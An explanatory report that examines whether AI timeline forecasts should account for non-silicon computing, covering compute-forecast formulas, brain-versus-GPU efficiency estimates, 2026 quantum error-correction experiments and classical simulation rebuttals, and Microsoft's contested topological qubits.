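# Should AI forecasts put weight on quantum, neuromorphic and biological computing?

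## How computing hardware enters an AI forecast

Almost all artificial intelligence runs on digital silicon chips, which represent numbers as ones and zeros using billions of tiny switches called transistors. Developers train the largest AI systems on many thousands of these chips at once. Quantum computers instead store information in the states of atoms or superconducting circuits, neuromorphic chips send brief pulses much as nerve cells do, and a few laboratories and companies grow living neurons on electrodes to compute with. If one of these became far cheaper or more powerful than silicon for AI work, a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of ability could be wrong by years. Most such forecasts leave this possibility out or cover it with one guessed number.

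A substrate is the physical medium that does the computing, such as silicon transistors, superconducting circuits or living neurons. An architecture is the way engineers organise a machine on a given substrate. A CPU (the general-purpose processor in a laptop) and a GPU (originally a graphics processor) are different architectures on the same substrate. GPUs are the best-known accelerators, meaning silicon chips built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. New architectures appear every few years, and forecasters have plenty of data on them. Mainstream computing last changed substrate in the 1950s and 1960s, when transistors replaced vacuum tubes.

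### The formula

Forecasters count computing in operations, usually floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The total that a developer uses to train a system is its training compute:

training compute = money spent × operations per dollar

Researchers also find ways to get the same result from fewer operations, so forecasters add a second line:

effective compute = training compute × gain from better algorithms

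In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a blogger's summary of the forecasting debate. Training GPT-3, that year's leading language model, took about 10²³ operations, or roughly a million dollars of computing at that price. If a better algorithm halves the operations needed, the same million dollars buys twice the effective compute on the same chips.

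Because the terms multiply, their growth rates multiply too. Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives recent figures from the research group Epoch AI, in which training compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improve 3.0-fold, so effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year.

A new kind of hardware would most naturally enter the forecast through operations per dollar. If living neurons or a new kind of circuit did the same arithmetic for less money, that term would jump, and everything calculated from it would change too. Quantum computers are harder to fit into the formula. Their individual operations are slow and expensive, but they could solve certain problems in far fewer steps. That gain belongs in the algorithm term, although only people who have a quantum computer can benefit from it.

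Different kinds of hardware are also hard to measure in the same units. *The Case for More Fine-Grained Tracking of Compute for AI*, a forum post, warns against directly comparing the speeds of even two silicon designs, because they can do different amounts of useful work per operation. A network of neurons has no operation count at all until someone chooses a rate for converting its activity into operations.

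### What the forecasts assume about substrates

The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Cotra wanted to know when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that makes the economy grow about ten times faster. She started from an estimate of the brain's computation, worked out how much training a comparable AI would need, and estimated when somebody could afford it. Her six methods for calculating the training requirement gave figures from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ operations. She weighted the six and got a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052.

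Cotra assumed that computing operations per dollar would double every 2.5 years and level off by 2100 after a millionfold improvement (six orders of magnitude). The recent doubling time had been closer to three or four years, but she expected new chips to restore the faster trend. She had much less evidence for the ceiling. In an interview with Filan (2021), published as *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra said that hardware had gained 12 orders of magnitude in 75 years and that progress was probably slowing, so she guessed it would gain half as many over the next 80. She mentioned optical computing, which uses light, as one reason to expect further progress. Her ceiling therefore includes some allowance for new substrates, but nobody can say how much, because she halved a past total rather than adding up the contributions of particular technologies.

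Cotra called her hardware estimates "unusually unstable", as Lennart Heim (2021) notes in *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of essays on hardware and AI. Heim also sets out the more detailed part of her reasoning, which covers roughly the next 20 years and reaches a 144-fold improvement. More efficient transistors supply a factor of 3 and chip designs suited to deep learning a factor of 6. Three further factors of 2 come from slower product cycles (chip-makers spread their research costs over more years, and buyers keep their chips for longer) and from economies of scale. These are all improvements to silicon, so Cotra neither assumed nor needed a change of substrate for the period she argued in detail.

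Doubling every 2.5 years takes about 50 years to reach a factor of a million, so growth reaches the cap around 2070. Cotra told Filan that the rate of progress mattered more to her answer than the cap did, and that a higher cap would hardly change the probabilities before 2050. In her model, a new substrate that arrived in 2075 would keep the curve rising a little longer. To move the median date, a new substrate would have to make computing cheaper within about the next two decades.

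Heim analyses only digital computing. He explains in the first essay of the series that digital machines dominate and that they are what he knows about. Neither reason is an argument that the alternatives will fail. Separately, he judged that quantum computing and other paradigms were unlikely to matter to AI progress for ten years because they were far less mature. After that, he thought they might compete on cost, but he was unsure whether they would speed AI up by much. His position is reasonable, but he spends only a few sentences on it, and half of the ten years has now passed.

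More recent work tends to settle by definition which hardware counts. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) is the hardware supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, a detailed story about very fast AI progress. It counts a device as "AI-relevant" only if the device passes one threshold for processing performance and another for performance per unit of chip area. This excludes a dish of neurons, which has no chip area in the required sense. Dean argues for his estimate that chips improve 1.35-fold a year, which he checks against announced and rumoured products, but he doesn't argue for limiting the definition to chips.

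This assumption does little harm in Dean's forecast, which runs only to the end of 2027, because no laboratory device goes from prototype to millions of units in under three years. Silicon chips have also kept pace with his forecast. His figures imply that the computing power of newly made AI chips would a little more than double each year, and in October 2026 Epoch AI reported growth of about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The assumption is riskier when others use it in longer forecasts. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, for example, draws heavily on Dean's work to project computing power to 2031.

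One forecast does consider new substrates, by estimating physical limits. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, published by the research organisation Forethought in 2025, estimates that better chips could raise effective compute about a hundredfold within the current paradigm. Technology close to Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that physics requires for erasing a bit, could raise it about a millionfold. Hardware beyond today's paradigm might therefore add up to a further factor of roughly 10,000, but this upper limit comes with no date or probability. Forethought's estimate for software is larger, at about 12 orders of magnitude.

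The case for expecting a new substrate by default rests on the long history of computing prices. Data collected by AI Impacts, a forecasting research project, show computing per dollar growing by 14 orders of magnitude between 1940 and 2014, as hardware moved through relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Anyone who extends that trend implicitly assumes more changes of this kind. The forum post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* explicitly argues that recent, slower trends capture only one paradigm, which will flatten as earlier ones did while another takes over. It fits a curve on which computing per dollar should already double in less than a year. The record since 2020 does not support that curve. Astral Codex Ten's review of Cotra's forecast finds that her guess of a 2.5-year doubling in computing per dollar came out close to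 the truth.

Her large error was in algorithms, which she and a later modeller, Tom Davidson, expected to improve by about 30% a year. The actual figure was about 200%. Over five years that difference compounds to a factor of about 65. A new substrate would have to make computing about 65 times cheaper to shift the forecast as much, so a forecaster with limited time has good reason to look at algorithms first.

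### A baseline chip

Claims about new hardware need a baseline, and this report uses Nvidia's B200, a GPU in wide use through 2025 and 2026. Dean gives its speed as 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, two and a half times that of its predecessor, the H100. He also projected that in 2026 each H100's worth of computing would on average cost $20,000 and use 700 watts, including everything around the chip. Scaling those averages up to a B200 gives its cost and power use.

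| Nvidia B200 | Approximate figure |
|---|---|
| Peak speed, 16-bit operations per second | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Power, chip alone | 1,000 watts |
| Power, with its share of the data centre | 1,750 watts |
| Operations per joule, chip alone | 2.5 × 10¹² |
| Operations per joule, with data centre | 1.4 × 10¹² |
| Total cost of ownership | $50,000 |

These are peak figures. In practice the chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and Dean assumes that training runs get about 40% of the peak.

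Energy efficiency is the main selling point of several alternatives. Heim notes that the usual measure of price-performance ignores running costs, but for a B200 the omission is small. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, four years of continuous running takes about $5,000 of electricity, a tenth of the total cost, so a rival chip with the same purchase price that used no power would save its owner only that much. Energy matters more where the grid cannot supply it at a reasonable price, which is a growing concern. Dean projected that AI data centres would need 29 gigawatts in 2026 and 62 in 2027. More efficient hardware would let a company with a fixed power supply run more chips. This benefit depends on local shortages, and the ratio of operations per joule overstates it.

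### The brain as a benchmark

The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, about as much as a dim light bulb. This low power use is the most common motivation for brain-like hardware, but comparing the brain's efficiency with a computer's requires an estimate of how much computing the brain does.

Cotra used an estimate by Joseph Carlsmith, her colleague at Open Philanthropy. In Astral Codex Ten's summary of the reasoning, the brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses (the junctions between neurons), each passes on a signal about once a second, and each signal is equivalent to about one operation, which gives 10¹⁵ operations per second. Neurons may also do complicated things internally, but Cotra told Filan that the brain has about a thousand synapses per neuron, so neurons would account for most of the total only if each did more than a thousand times as much work as a synapse. To allow for considerable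 error, Carlsmith gave a range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

Dividing by 20 watts gives operations per joule, to set against the B200's 2.5 × 10¹² for the chip alone.

| Brain's operations per second | Operations per joule | Against the B200 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (low end) | 5 × 10¹¹ | chip 5 times better |
| 10¹⁵ (central) | 5 × 10¹³ | brain 20 times better |
| 10¹⁷ (high end) | 5 × 10¹⁵ | brain 2,000 times better |

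So the brain's energy efficiency is somewhere between five times worse and two thousand times better than that of a chip already on sale. Smaller choices also change the estimate. Including the energy used by the chip's data centre raises the brain's central advantage from a factor of 20 to about 35. Including the energy used by the body, which is about 100 watts at rest, then lowers it to 7. If we count operations on 4-bit numbers, which many AI systems now use, Nvidia's headline figure of 2 × 10¹³ operations per joule leaves the brain ahead by a factor of two or three. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) derives a ceiling of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ for silicon, so chips still have room to improve.

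A more serious problem is that the comparison uses two different kinds of number. The chip's speed is a specification, calculated from how many multiplying circuits it has and how often each one fires, and any buyer can check it. The brain's figure is an estimate of how much computing power a digital computer would need to do what a brain does at the same speed, if somebody knew the brain's software. Nobody has counted operations in a brain, and the rate of one operation per synaptic signal is a modelling choice. People also can't redirect the estimated 10¹⁵ operations per second to other tasks such as arithmetic, where a person with a pencil manages perhaps one multiplication every few seconds.

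For these reasons the ratio cannot go into the compute formula as a gain in operations per dollar. The brain does show that human thought can run on 20 watts, which is a good reason to study how. But the ratio doesn't separate the saving due to the substrate from the saving due to how the brain learns and organises itself, which engineers could copy on ordinary chips. Cotra compared evolved and designed things more generally and found that which is better depends on the measure. Her example was the solar panel, which converts sunlight more efficiently than a leaf but costs far more to make.

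### Four questions for every candidate

Quantum systems have drawn the most attention and money of the unconventional approaches, according to GESDA's *Unconventional Computing*, a survey of emerging technologies. Their basic unit, the qubit, is the quantum counterpart of a bit and can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Physical qubits make errors so often that engineers encode one logical qubit in several physical ones so that they can find and correct the errors.

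Units in a spiking neural network send brief pulses only when active, whereas an ordinary neural network computes a number for every unit at every step. Spiking networks can run on neuromorphic chips, which borrow features of the brain. Most of these chips are silicon, so they are new architectures rather than new substrates, but they depart far enough from the usual arithmetic that forecasts based on accelerators do not cover them. Brain organoids are small three-dimensional tissues, grown from stem cells, that contain living neurons. Researchers are trying to get them to carry out computing tasks.

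Quantum, neuromorphic and biological computers have too little in common to rank by a single measurement. But the same four questions apply to each, and all four answers must be yes before that kind of computer can change the course of AI by replacing silicon.

1. Does it work? Somebody must have shown the device computing, in measurements that other groups can check. A promising component is not yet a computer.

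2. Does it fit the workload? The most capable AI systems spend most of their time multiplying large matrices and moving numbers in and out of memory. A machine may be excellent at some other problem and no help with this one.

3. Does it beat the silicon of its day on cost? If operations per dollar double every 2.5 years, silicon will be 16 times cheaper in ten years. A device that would undercut today's chips tenfold, but takes a decade to reach the market, will arrive as the more expensive option.

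4. Can manufacturers build it at scale in time? The lead time, from the first working laboratory device to wide use in computers, has to fit inside the period of the forecast, and wide use now means enormous quantities. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, by Epoch AI's count, the chip company Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the accelerators it makes for Google, equal in computing power to two million H100s.

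## Error-corrected quantum computers in 2026

Whether a quantum computer works depends mostly on how well its builders control errors. On today's best machines, an operation on two qubits fails roughly once in a thousand times, and useful calculations need far more than a thousand operations. Breaking RSA-2048 encryption, for example, takes about 700 million three-qubit operations on 1,399 qubits (Proctor, Hart and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers*). Better physical qubits alone are unlikely to close this gap, so builders are relying on error correction.

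### How error correction works

The simplest protection against errors is redundancy. Suppose an engineer stores one ordinary bit as three copies, 000 or 111, and each copy has a 1% chance of flipping. A majority vote gives the wrong answer only if at least two copies flip, which happens about 0.03% of the time.

Qubits need a subtler version of this, because quantum mechanics doesn't allow anyone to copy an unknown qubit, and measuring a qubit destroys its combination of 0 and 1. Engineers therefore spread the state of one logical qubit over several physical qubits and measure only how those qubits compare with each other. In the three-bit example, they would check whether bits 1 and 2 agree and whether bits 2 and 3 agree. If only the first pair disagrees, bit 1 has flipped. If only the second pair disagrees, bit 3 has flipped, and if both pairs disagree, bit 2 has flipped. The checks locate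 the error without revealing whether the stored value was 0 or 1.

A quantum computer repeats this in cycles. In each cycle, extra physical qubits interact with small groups of the data qubits, and the machine then measures the extra qubits. A decoder, which is a program on an ordinary computer, uses these measurements to work out which errors most likely happened, and the control software accounts for them. Qubits can also have phase errors, which disturb the relation between the 0 and 1 parts of their state, so a quantum code needs another set of checks for those.

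The extra qubits and operations can fail too, so redundancy brings more errors as well as more protection. It helps only if the physical error rate is below a certain threshold. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, give the usual formula:

logical error rate ∝ (p / p_th)^((d+1)/2)

Here p is the physical error rate, p_th is the threshold, and d is the code's distance, the smallest number of physical errors that can change the stored information without any check detecting them. A distance-3 code can correct any single error, a distance-5 code any two, and a distance-7 code any three. Each increase of 2 in distance divides the logical error rate by p_th/p, a ratio physicists call Λ (lambda). If Λ is 10, a modest number of extra qubits cuts the logical error rate to a tenth, but if Λ is below 1, adding qubits raises the error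 rate.

Detecting errors without correcting them takes fewer qubits. A distance-3 code can detect any two errors but can correct only one, because two errors may produce the same check results as a different single error. When a check shows a problem, the operator discards the whole run and starts again. This works well for short calculations, but hardly any run of a long calculation would finish without an error.

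### Results from Helios

Helios is a 98-qubit computer built by Quantinuum. Its qubits are electrically charged barium atoms, which the machine moves so that any two can interact. On most chips, each qubit interacts only with its neighbours, which rules out some of the more compact error-correcting codes.

*Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues, September 2026) reports tests of a code that stores two logical qubits in 20 data qubits. The surface code, the standard design for chips, needs about 3.5 times as many for similar protection. Over 20 cycles of storage, the measured error rate was 4.6 in 100,000 per logical qubit per cycle, with a plausible range of 2 to 11 in 100,000. In random sequences of operations on the two logical qubits, the error rate was 28 in 100,000 per two-qubit operation. The rate for bare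 physical qubits in the same test was about 120 in 100,000, so encoding made the operations roughly four times more reliable.

Those figures include every run. The decoder estimates how likely each correction is to be right, and when the team discarded the least certain 0.4% of runs, the storage error fell about fivefold, to 9.3 × 10⁻⁶. Anyone comparing error rates therefore needs to know whether the experimenters discarded any runs, even a few in a thousand.

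The best-known Helios result came a month later. Hughes (2026), in *'A new record in quantum error correction'*, reported in November that the machine had reached a failure rate of 0.0005%. The figure comes from the experiment by Lavasani and colleagues, which Quantinuum had announced on 19 October. They encoded one logical qubit in a known state, ran 20 cycles of error correction and checked whether the state had survived. In 29,000 runs they found three failures, or about 0.0005% per cycle.

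Quantinuum described its result as five errors per million operations, but each "operation" was a storage cycle in which the logical qubit did no computing. EconoTimes' *Quantinuum Records Three Failures in 580,000 Quantum Memory Checks* (2026) made the same point when the result came out. With only three failures, the rate is also uncertain by a factor of about two.

The team used a family of codes called colour codes and tested three sizes, all without discarding runs:

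| Code distance | Physical qubits per logical qubit | Failures | Error per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 178 in 15,840 runs | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 37 | 17 in 21,600 runs | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 7 | 73 | 3 in 29,000 runs | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

Λ is about 12 when fitted to all three sizes. This matters more to a forecaster than the record itself, because it can be used to estimate how many qubits a useful machine would need. The RSA-2048 calculation would need about 1,400 logical qubits to stay intact for at least 700 million cycles if its operations ran one after another, which gives roughly 10¹² chances to fail. If Λ stayed at 12, a colour code would need distance 21 to push the error rate below one in 10¹². Each logical qubit takes 661 physical qubits at that distance, for a total of about 900,000.

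Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories has given a similar figure for a useful machine, "less than a million physical qubits", according to *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026). The 900,000 figure is only rough, because it extrapolates a long way from distance 7 and leaves out the extra qubits needed to prepare the hardest operations. Still, it is nearly ten thousand times the number of qubits in Helios.

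Computing with logical qubits is harder than storing them. Lavasani and colleagues also ran operations on two logical qubits at distance 5 and found an error rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵ per two-qubit operation, 14 times the record error rate for storage. They could not try distance 7, because two logical qubits of that size need 146 physical qubits.

Both Helios teams benchmarked only Clifford operations, a limited family that suits these codes well. An ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any circuit made only of Clifford operations, so a quantum computer needs at least one other kind to offer an advantage. The usual choice is the T gate, which takes far more resources to protect from errors.

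Proctor and colleagues tested error-corrected T gates on up to eight logical qubits in Helios. They measured the largest random circuit a machine could run while keeping at least 61% of the signal. Helios could run 40 operations on four logical qubits with error correction, and 1,504 operations on 16 physical qubits without it. The researchers used a simple code rather than the best available, so the gap should narrow. For now, error correction makes Helios better at storing information and at Clifford operations, but worse at general computation.

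### The IBM and Chicago experiment

On 30 July 2026, IBM and the University of Chicago announced that they had performed a calculation beyond the practical reach of ordinary computers. IBM (2026) said that a new error correction method had encoded 70 logical qubits, and in December Rojas was still describing them as error-corrected. But Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026) write in the scientific paper, *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, that they instead used error detection and kept only the runs in which no check found a problem.

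The qubit counts show this too. In the version IBM announced, 70 data qubits shared 27 check qubits, which is about 1.4 physical qubits per logical qubit. Even the smallest colour code on Helios uses 13 per logical qubit. IBM's 27 check qubits can reveal an error, but they are too few to locate it well enough to fix it.

The task was to sample from a random circuit. The machine runs the same circuit many times, and each run produces a string of zeros and ones. Some strings should come up more often than others, and the challenge for an ordinary computer is to produce strings with the same probabilities. The strings have no practical use. The announced circuit had 2,415 two-qubit gates and 468 T gates, and the team collected 2,051 accepted strings in about 16 minutes.

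Martiel and colleagues later replaced this experiment in their paper with one on 64 data qubits and 12 check qubits. Discarding all but about one run in 2,600 lowered the effective error rate of the gates from about 0.2% to 0.02%. Even so, the team could guarantee only that the surviving runs had a fidelity of at least 0.349, where 1 is a perfect match to the intended quantum state. For the announced version, the guaranteed minimum was 0.284.

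The guarantee is the experiment's main advance. It is hard to show that a quantum computer ran a circuit correctly if nobody can simulate that circuit. The team therefore started with a circuit of only Clifford operations, so they could measure its fidelity directly. They then added T gates only where the gates would not affect the checks, so the checks would still catch the same errors. T gates add almost no noise on IBM's hardware, because the control software implements them by adjusting later pulses. The team estimated that adding them could lower the fidelity by at most about 0.01.

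Martiel and colleagues acknowledge that error detection cannot scale indefinitely, because too many runs would have to be discarded. Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, disagree about the reason. They calculate that the share of accepted runs falls more slowly than one might expect, because errors can cancel out in the checks, and argue that the bigger problem is the growing number of undetected errors in accepted runs. If either group is right, large machines will need error correction.

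### How classical computers answered

IBM's researchers posted several versions of the experiment on the Quantum Advantage Tracker, a public site where other teams can try to match such results on ordinary computers. Press accounts often conflate the versions, which differ in their circuits and in how well they have withstood those attempts.

| Tracker number | Quantum experiment | Classical answer |
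|---|---|---|
| 151 | 70 data qubits in a line, no T gates inside the circuit; 1,726 strings in 33 minutes | Qiu and colleagues: the same number of strings in 21 minutes on 8 GPUs |
| 228, announced in July | 70 data qubits in a line, 468 T gates; 2,051 strings in 16 minutes | Manabe and colleagues: probabilities of all 2,051 strings in 37 minutes on 256 GPUs |
| 245 | 64 data qubits in a ring, 314 T gates; 1,389 strings in 14.5 minutes | Qiu and colleagues: the same number of strings in 14.4 minutes on 8 GPUs |
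| 264 | 64 data qubits, with more T gates early in the circuit | Beyond the methods of Qiu and colleagues |

Within weeks of the July version, *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment* (Manabe, Gu and Pan, 2026) described a way to simulate it on GPUs. A straightforward simulation follows all 70 qubits forward in time and needs a table of 2⁷⁰ numbers, which no computer can hold. Because the qubits formed a line with two open ends, Manabe, Gu and Pan could instead start at one end and work along it qubit by qubit. Their largest table had 2³⁵ numbers and fitted in the memory of eight H100 GPUs, and they used 32 such groups at once. They estimated that generating strings of the same quality as IBM's would take about 11 minutes on the same hardware, but they didn't run that calculation.

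Manabe and colleagues also confirmed that IBM's machine had performed as its team said. They used the exact probabilities to estimate the fidelity at about 0.35, consistent with the guaranteed minimum of 0.284. IBM's researchers then posted the 64-qubit version, which joined the ends of the line into a ring and so removed the convenient starting point.

In November, Qiu and colleagues matched both that version and the older one without T gates inside the circuit, using eight H200 GPUs each time. The experimenters had estimated that simulating the 70-qubit circuit could take up to 10²⁵ seconds. Qiu and colleagues showed that half of its output bits are uniformly random, so they drew those at random and calculated the other half from them.

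For the 64-qubit circuit, they used the position of the T gates. The checks cover the early part of the circuit well and leave few places for T gates there, so 278 of the 314 T gates are in the last ten of the 73 layers. A gate this late affects few other qubits and adds little to the computation needed to simulate the circuit. Their strings had a guaranteed fidelity of at least 0.908, compared with 0.349 for the quantum computer. Making the result checkable had also made the circuit easier to simulate, although Qiu and colleagues show that this trade-off does not always hold.

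IBM's team answered with version 264, which has 35 T gates in the first half of the circuit, where the previous version had almost none. Its guaranteed fidelity is lower, at 0.162, but the methods that beat the earlier versions do not work on it. A separate claim also stands so far. *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (Sedrakyan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports sampling a 78-qubit circuit on an IBM machine without error detection. It estimates that the Frontier supercomputer would need over a thousand years to do the same, but the fidelity is only about 0.0002, and the paper is dated 1 December. Since earlier claims were beaten, neither of these has stood long enough to count as settled.

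For an AI forecast, the exact boundary matters less than the kind of task involved. The experimenters chose a problem that suits quantum computers as well as possible and has no other use. Even so, eight GPUs kept up with the quantum machine on two versions of it.

### Speed

Proctor and colleagues also measured how fast these machines work. Their unit is one operation in a standard family of random circuits, and they adjusted the speeds for errors. The last row adds the B200 accelerator for comparison.

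| Machine | Largest successful circuit (operations) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Google Willow, physical qubits | 216 | 2.0 × 10⁷ |
| IBM Boston, physical qubits | 204 | 3.1 × 10⁵ |
| Helios, physical qubits | 1,504 | 303 |
| Helios, logical qubits | 40 | 4.9 |
| Nvidia B200 | no comparable limit | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ |

The B200 performs about 500 trillion operations in the time Helios takes to perform one on logical qubits, so a quantum computer could compete only on problems it can solve in enormously fewer steps. The ratio does not measure usefulness, because the two kinds of operation do different things, and it does not establish whether machine learning offers such savings.

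Google's and IBM's chips are much faster than Helios because they don't have to move atoms, but they make more errors. Error correction slows any machine further, since each logical operation takes many physical ones.

For some scientific problems, though, circuit size may be a bigger obstacle than speed. Proctor and colleagues estimate that the RSA-2048 calculation needs a circuit of 250 million of their operations, run at 5,700 per second to finish in five days. An energy calculation for FeMoco, a molecule that bacteria use to make fertiliser from air, needs 340 million at 800 per second. The superconducting chips already exceed both speeds on physical qubits, and Helios is not far below 800 per second. But the circuits are about 100,000 times larger than any that current machines can run.

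Quantinuum's machines have doubled the size of circuit they can run about every 1.4 years, and IBM's about every 2.1 years. If those trends continued, useful machines would arrive between 2050 and 2070. But that projection is for physical qubits, and error correction could bring useful machines much sooner. When physical error rates are below the threshold, each increase in code distance divides the logical error rate by a factor Λ, so progress could speed up sharply once companies can build machines with many thousands of low-error qubits.

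### Roadmaps and DARPA's test

The companies building these machines expect to get there far sooner than the trends suggest. Quantinuum aims to have a fault-tolerant computer, meaning one that keeps errors under control throughout a calculation, by 2029. In its June 2025 roadmap, IBM plans a machine with 200 logical qubits that can run 100 million operations in 2029, and one with 2,000 logical qubits that can run a billion operations in 2033. The 2033 machine would be roughly large enough for the RSA-2048 and FeMoco calculations. These are companies' plans for their own products, and experiments so far support them only in part. The value of Λ on Helios is very encouraging, but nobody has yet run a large error-corrected calculation with T gates.

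DARPA, the United States military research agency, is checking such plans independently. Through its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, it is assessing whether any approach can produce, by 2033, a computer worth more than it costs to run. Companies first describe the machine they want to build, then defend a detailed plan for developing it. In the final stage, DARPA's experts test whether the hardware can perform as promised.

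The first companies to reach that level of testing were Microsoft, which is developing a topological qubit design called the tetron, and PsiQuantum, which uses particles of light. DARPA selected them in February 2025 through an earlier programme that is now part of the initiative. IBM and Quantinuum entered the middle stage in November 2025. A company could pass by building a machine that is worth its cost for chemistry or materials science, even if it were never useful for AI.

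## Microsoft's topological qubits

A calculation as long as breaking RSA-2048 would need about 660 of today's best physical qubits for each logical qubit. Microsoft hopes to need far fewer by building a physical qubit that rarely makes errors. Its topological qubit would store information in widely separated parts of a material, so local noise could not easily disturb it. Physicists still disagree about whether Microsoft has made one.

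### Majorana zero modes

The device starts with a thin semiconductor wire in contact with a superconductor. Electrons in a superconductor travel in pairs, and an unpaired electron needs a minimum amount of extra energy, called the gap. A piece of superconductor therefore normally has more energy with an odd number of electrons than with an even number.

Theory predicts an exception. In a strong magnetic field and at the right voltage, the wire should enter a topological phase, in which one unpaired electron can join without raising the wire's energy. That electron's state is divided between the two ends of the wire, and physicists call the two halves Majorana zero modes. The wire then has two states of equal energy, one with an even number of electrons and one with an odd number, and this parity stores the information. Measuring one end alone does not reveal the parity, and noise at one end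 cannot change it.

Two things can still go wrong. A stray unpaired electron can enter the wire and flip its parity, which physicists call quasiparticle poisoning. The two halves can also overlap, because each one fades gradually along the wire. The overlap gives the even and odd states slightly different energies, and the difference between them is the splitting. Both problems should shrink exponentially:

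stray electrons from heat ∝ exp(−Δ / kT)

splitting ≈ Δ × exp(−L / ξ)

Δ is the gap in the topological phase, kT is the thermal energy, L is the length of the wire and ξ is the distance over which each half fades. Microsoft Quantum's *20 Second Parity Lifetime in an InAs-Pb Tetron Device* (2026) gives the second formula and reports raising the gap from about 30 to 70 microelectronvolts (µeV). At a twentieth of a degree above absolute zero, kT is about 4.3 µeV, so the larger gap would reduce the first factor from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 12 million. It would also shorten ξ. If ξ were half a micrometre, every extra micrometre of wire would divide the splitting by about seven.

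The first formula applies only to electrons freed by heat. Stray radiation can also break electron pairs, and a large topological gap does not protect against the resulting high-energy electrons.

### The tetron

Microsoft's design, the tetron, joins two parallel wires with a superconducting bridge to form an H. It needs two wires because an isolated device keeps the same total parity, so a single wire could not be in a combination of even and odd. Each wire in the latest version is 3.5 micrometres long and 35 nanometres wide, and each of the four free ends should have a Majorana zero mode. If the total number of electrons is even, either both wires have an even number or both have an odd number, and these two possibilities are the qubit's 0 and 1.

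Engineers operate a tetron by measuring the parity of pairs of zero modes. A Z measurement uses the pair at the two ends of one wire and shows whether the qubit is 0 or 1. An X measurement uses a pair on the same side of the H, one from each wire. *Proposing one-sided tetrons as topological qubits for Majorana-based quantum computation* (Stanescu and Tewari, 2026) explains that a state with a definite Z parity cannot have a definite X parity. Measuring X on a qubit known to be 0 therefore puts it into an equal combination of 0 and 1. A quantum computer needs both measurements, because with only Z the device would be a very stable ordinary bit.

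To make either measurement, engineers connect the two chosen ends to a quantum dot, a tiny region that holds a controllable number of electrons. The dot and the tetron form a loop, and a magnetic field through the loop makes the two paths around it interfere. The interference depends on the parity and shifts the dot's capacitance, which a radio-frequency circuit can detect.

The parity lifetime is how long a reading stays the same before it switches at random. Stray electrons set the Z lifetime, and Stanescu and Tewari note that the overlap between the states at the wire's ends hardly affects it. The X lifetime depends strongly on that overlap, so the exponential benefit of longer wires should appear in X measurements. A long Z lifetime is little evidence of that benefit.

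### The retraction and the gap protocol

In 2018 a team that included Microsoft researchers reported in *Nature* that current entered the end of a nanowire at exactly the rate predicted for a Majorana zero mode. The team retracted the paper in 2021. *Microsoft's upgraded Majorana quantum computing chip fizzles with physicists* (Howlett, 2026) reports that outside experts had pointed out that imperfections in the material could have produced the same data. The team also acknowledged that its full set of measurements did not support the exact value it had claimed.

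Impurities can trap ordinary electron states near zero energy, and these look much like Majorana zero modes when measured from only one end of a wire. Microsoft Quantum's *Response to recent comments on Phys. Rev. B 107, 245423 (2023)* (2025) acknowledges the general problem that no single measurement can uniquely identify a topological phase in a real device.

Microsoft's solution, published in 2023, was the topological gap protocol, which combines several measurements into one pass-or-fail test. Engineers first scan a wide range of magnetic fields and voltages for settings at which both ends of the wire show a peak in conductance at zero voltage. They then spend about 24 hours on a finer scan around those settings, measuring the current that passes through the whole wire. This second scan reveals the gap, which should close and reopen as the wire enters the topological phase. The software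 defines the gap as the highest voltage at which conductance through the wire stays below 5% of its maximum.

The team tested the protocol on simulated wires, where they knew the right answer. They found no false positives and calculated that a region that passes has less than an 8% chance of not being topological. They said this estimate holds only if the simulated data come from the same distribution as data from real devices.

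That condition covers how often real wires are topological. In the simulations, 37% of the settings that survived the first scan were topological. Suppose, for illustration, that a test passes half of all topological regions and 1% of the others. About 3% of the passes would be false if 37% of the candidates were topological, but two-thirds would be false if only 1% were. Physicists have no independent way to find the true share in real wires, so the 8% figure depends heavily on the simulations.

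### Majorana 1

In February 2025 Microsoft announced Majorana 1, presenting it as the first quantum chip built from topological qubits. The accompanying *Nature* paper made the narrower claim that the team could read the parity of one wire in a single attempt. The team's conference abstract, *Towards topological quantum computing using InAs-Al hybrid devices*, describes the design as "compatible with future tests of fusion rules", meaning tests of how Majorana zero modes combine.

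In a note published with the referees' reports on the paper, *Nature*'s editors wrote that the results were not evidence for Majorana zero modes in the devices, and that they were publishing the work for its device architecture. Microsoft's announcement therefore went well beyond what the journal had accepted.

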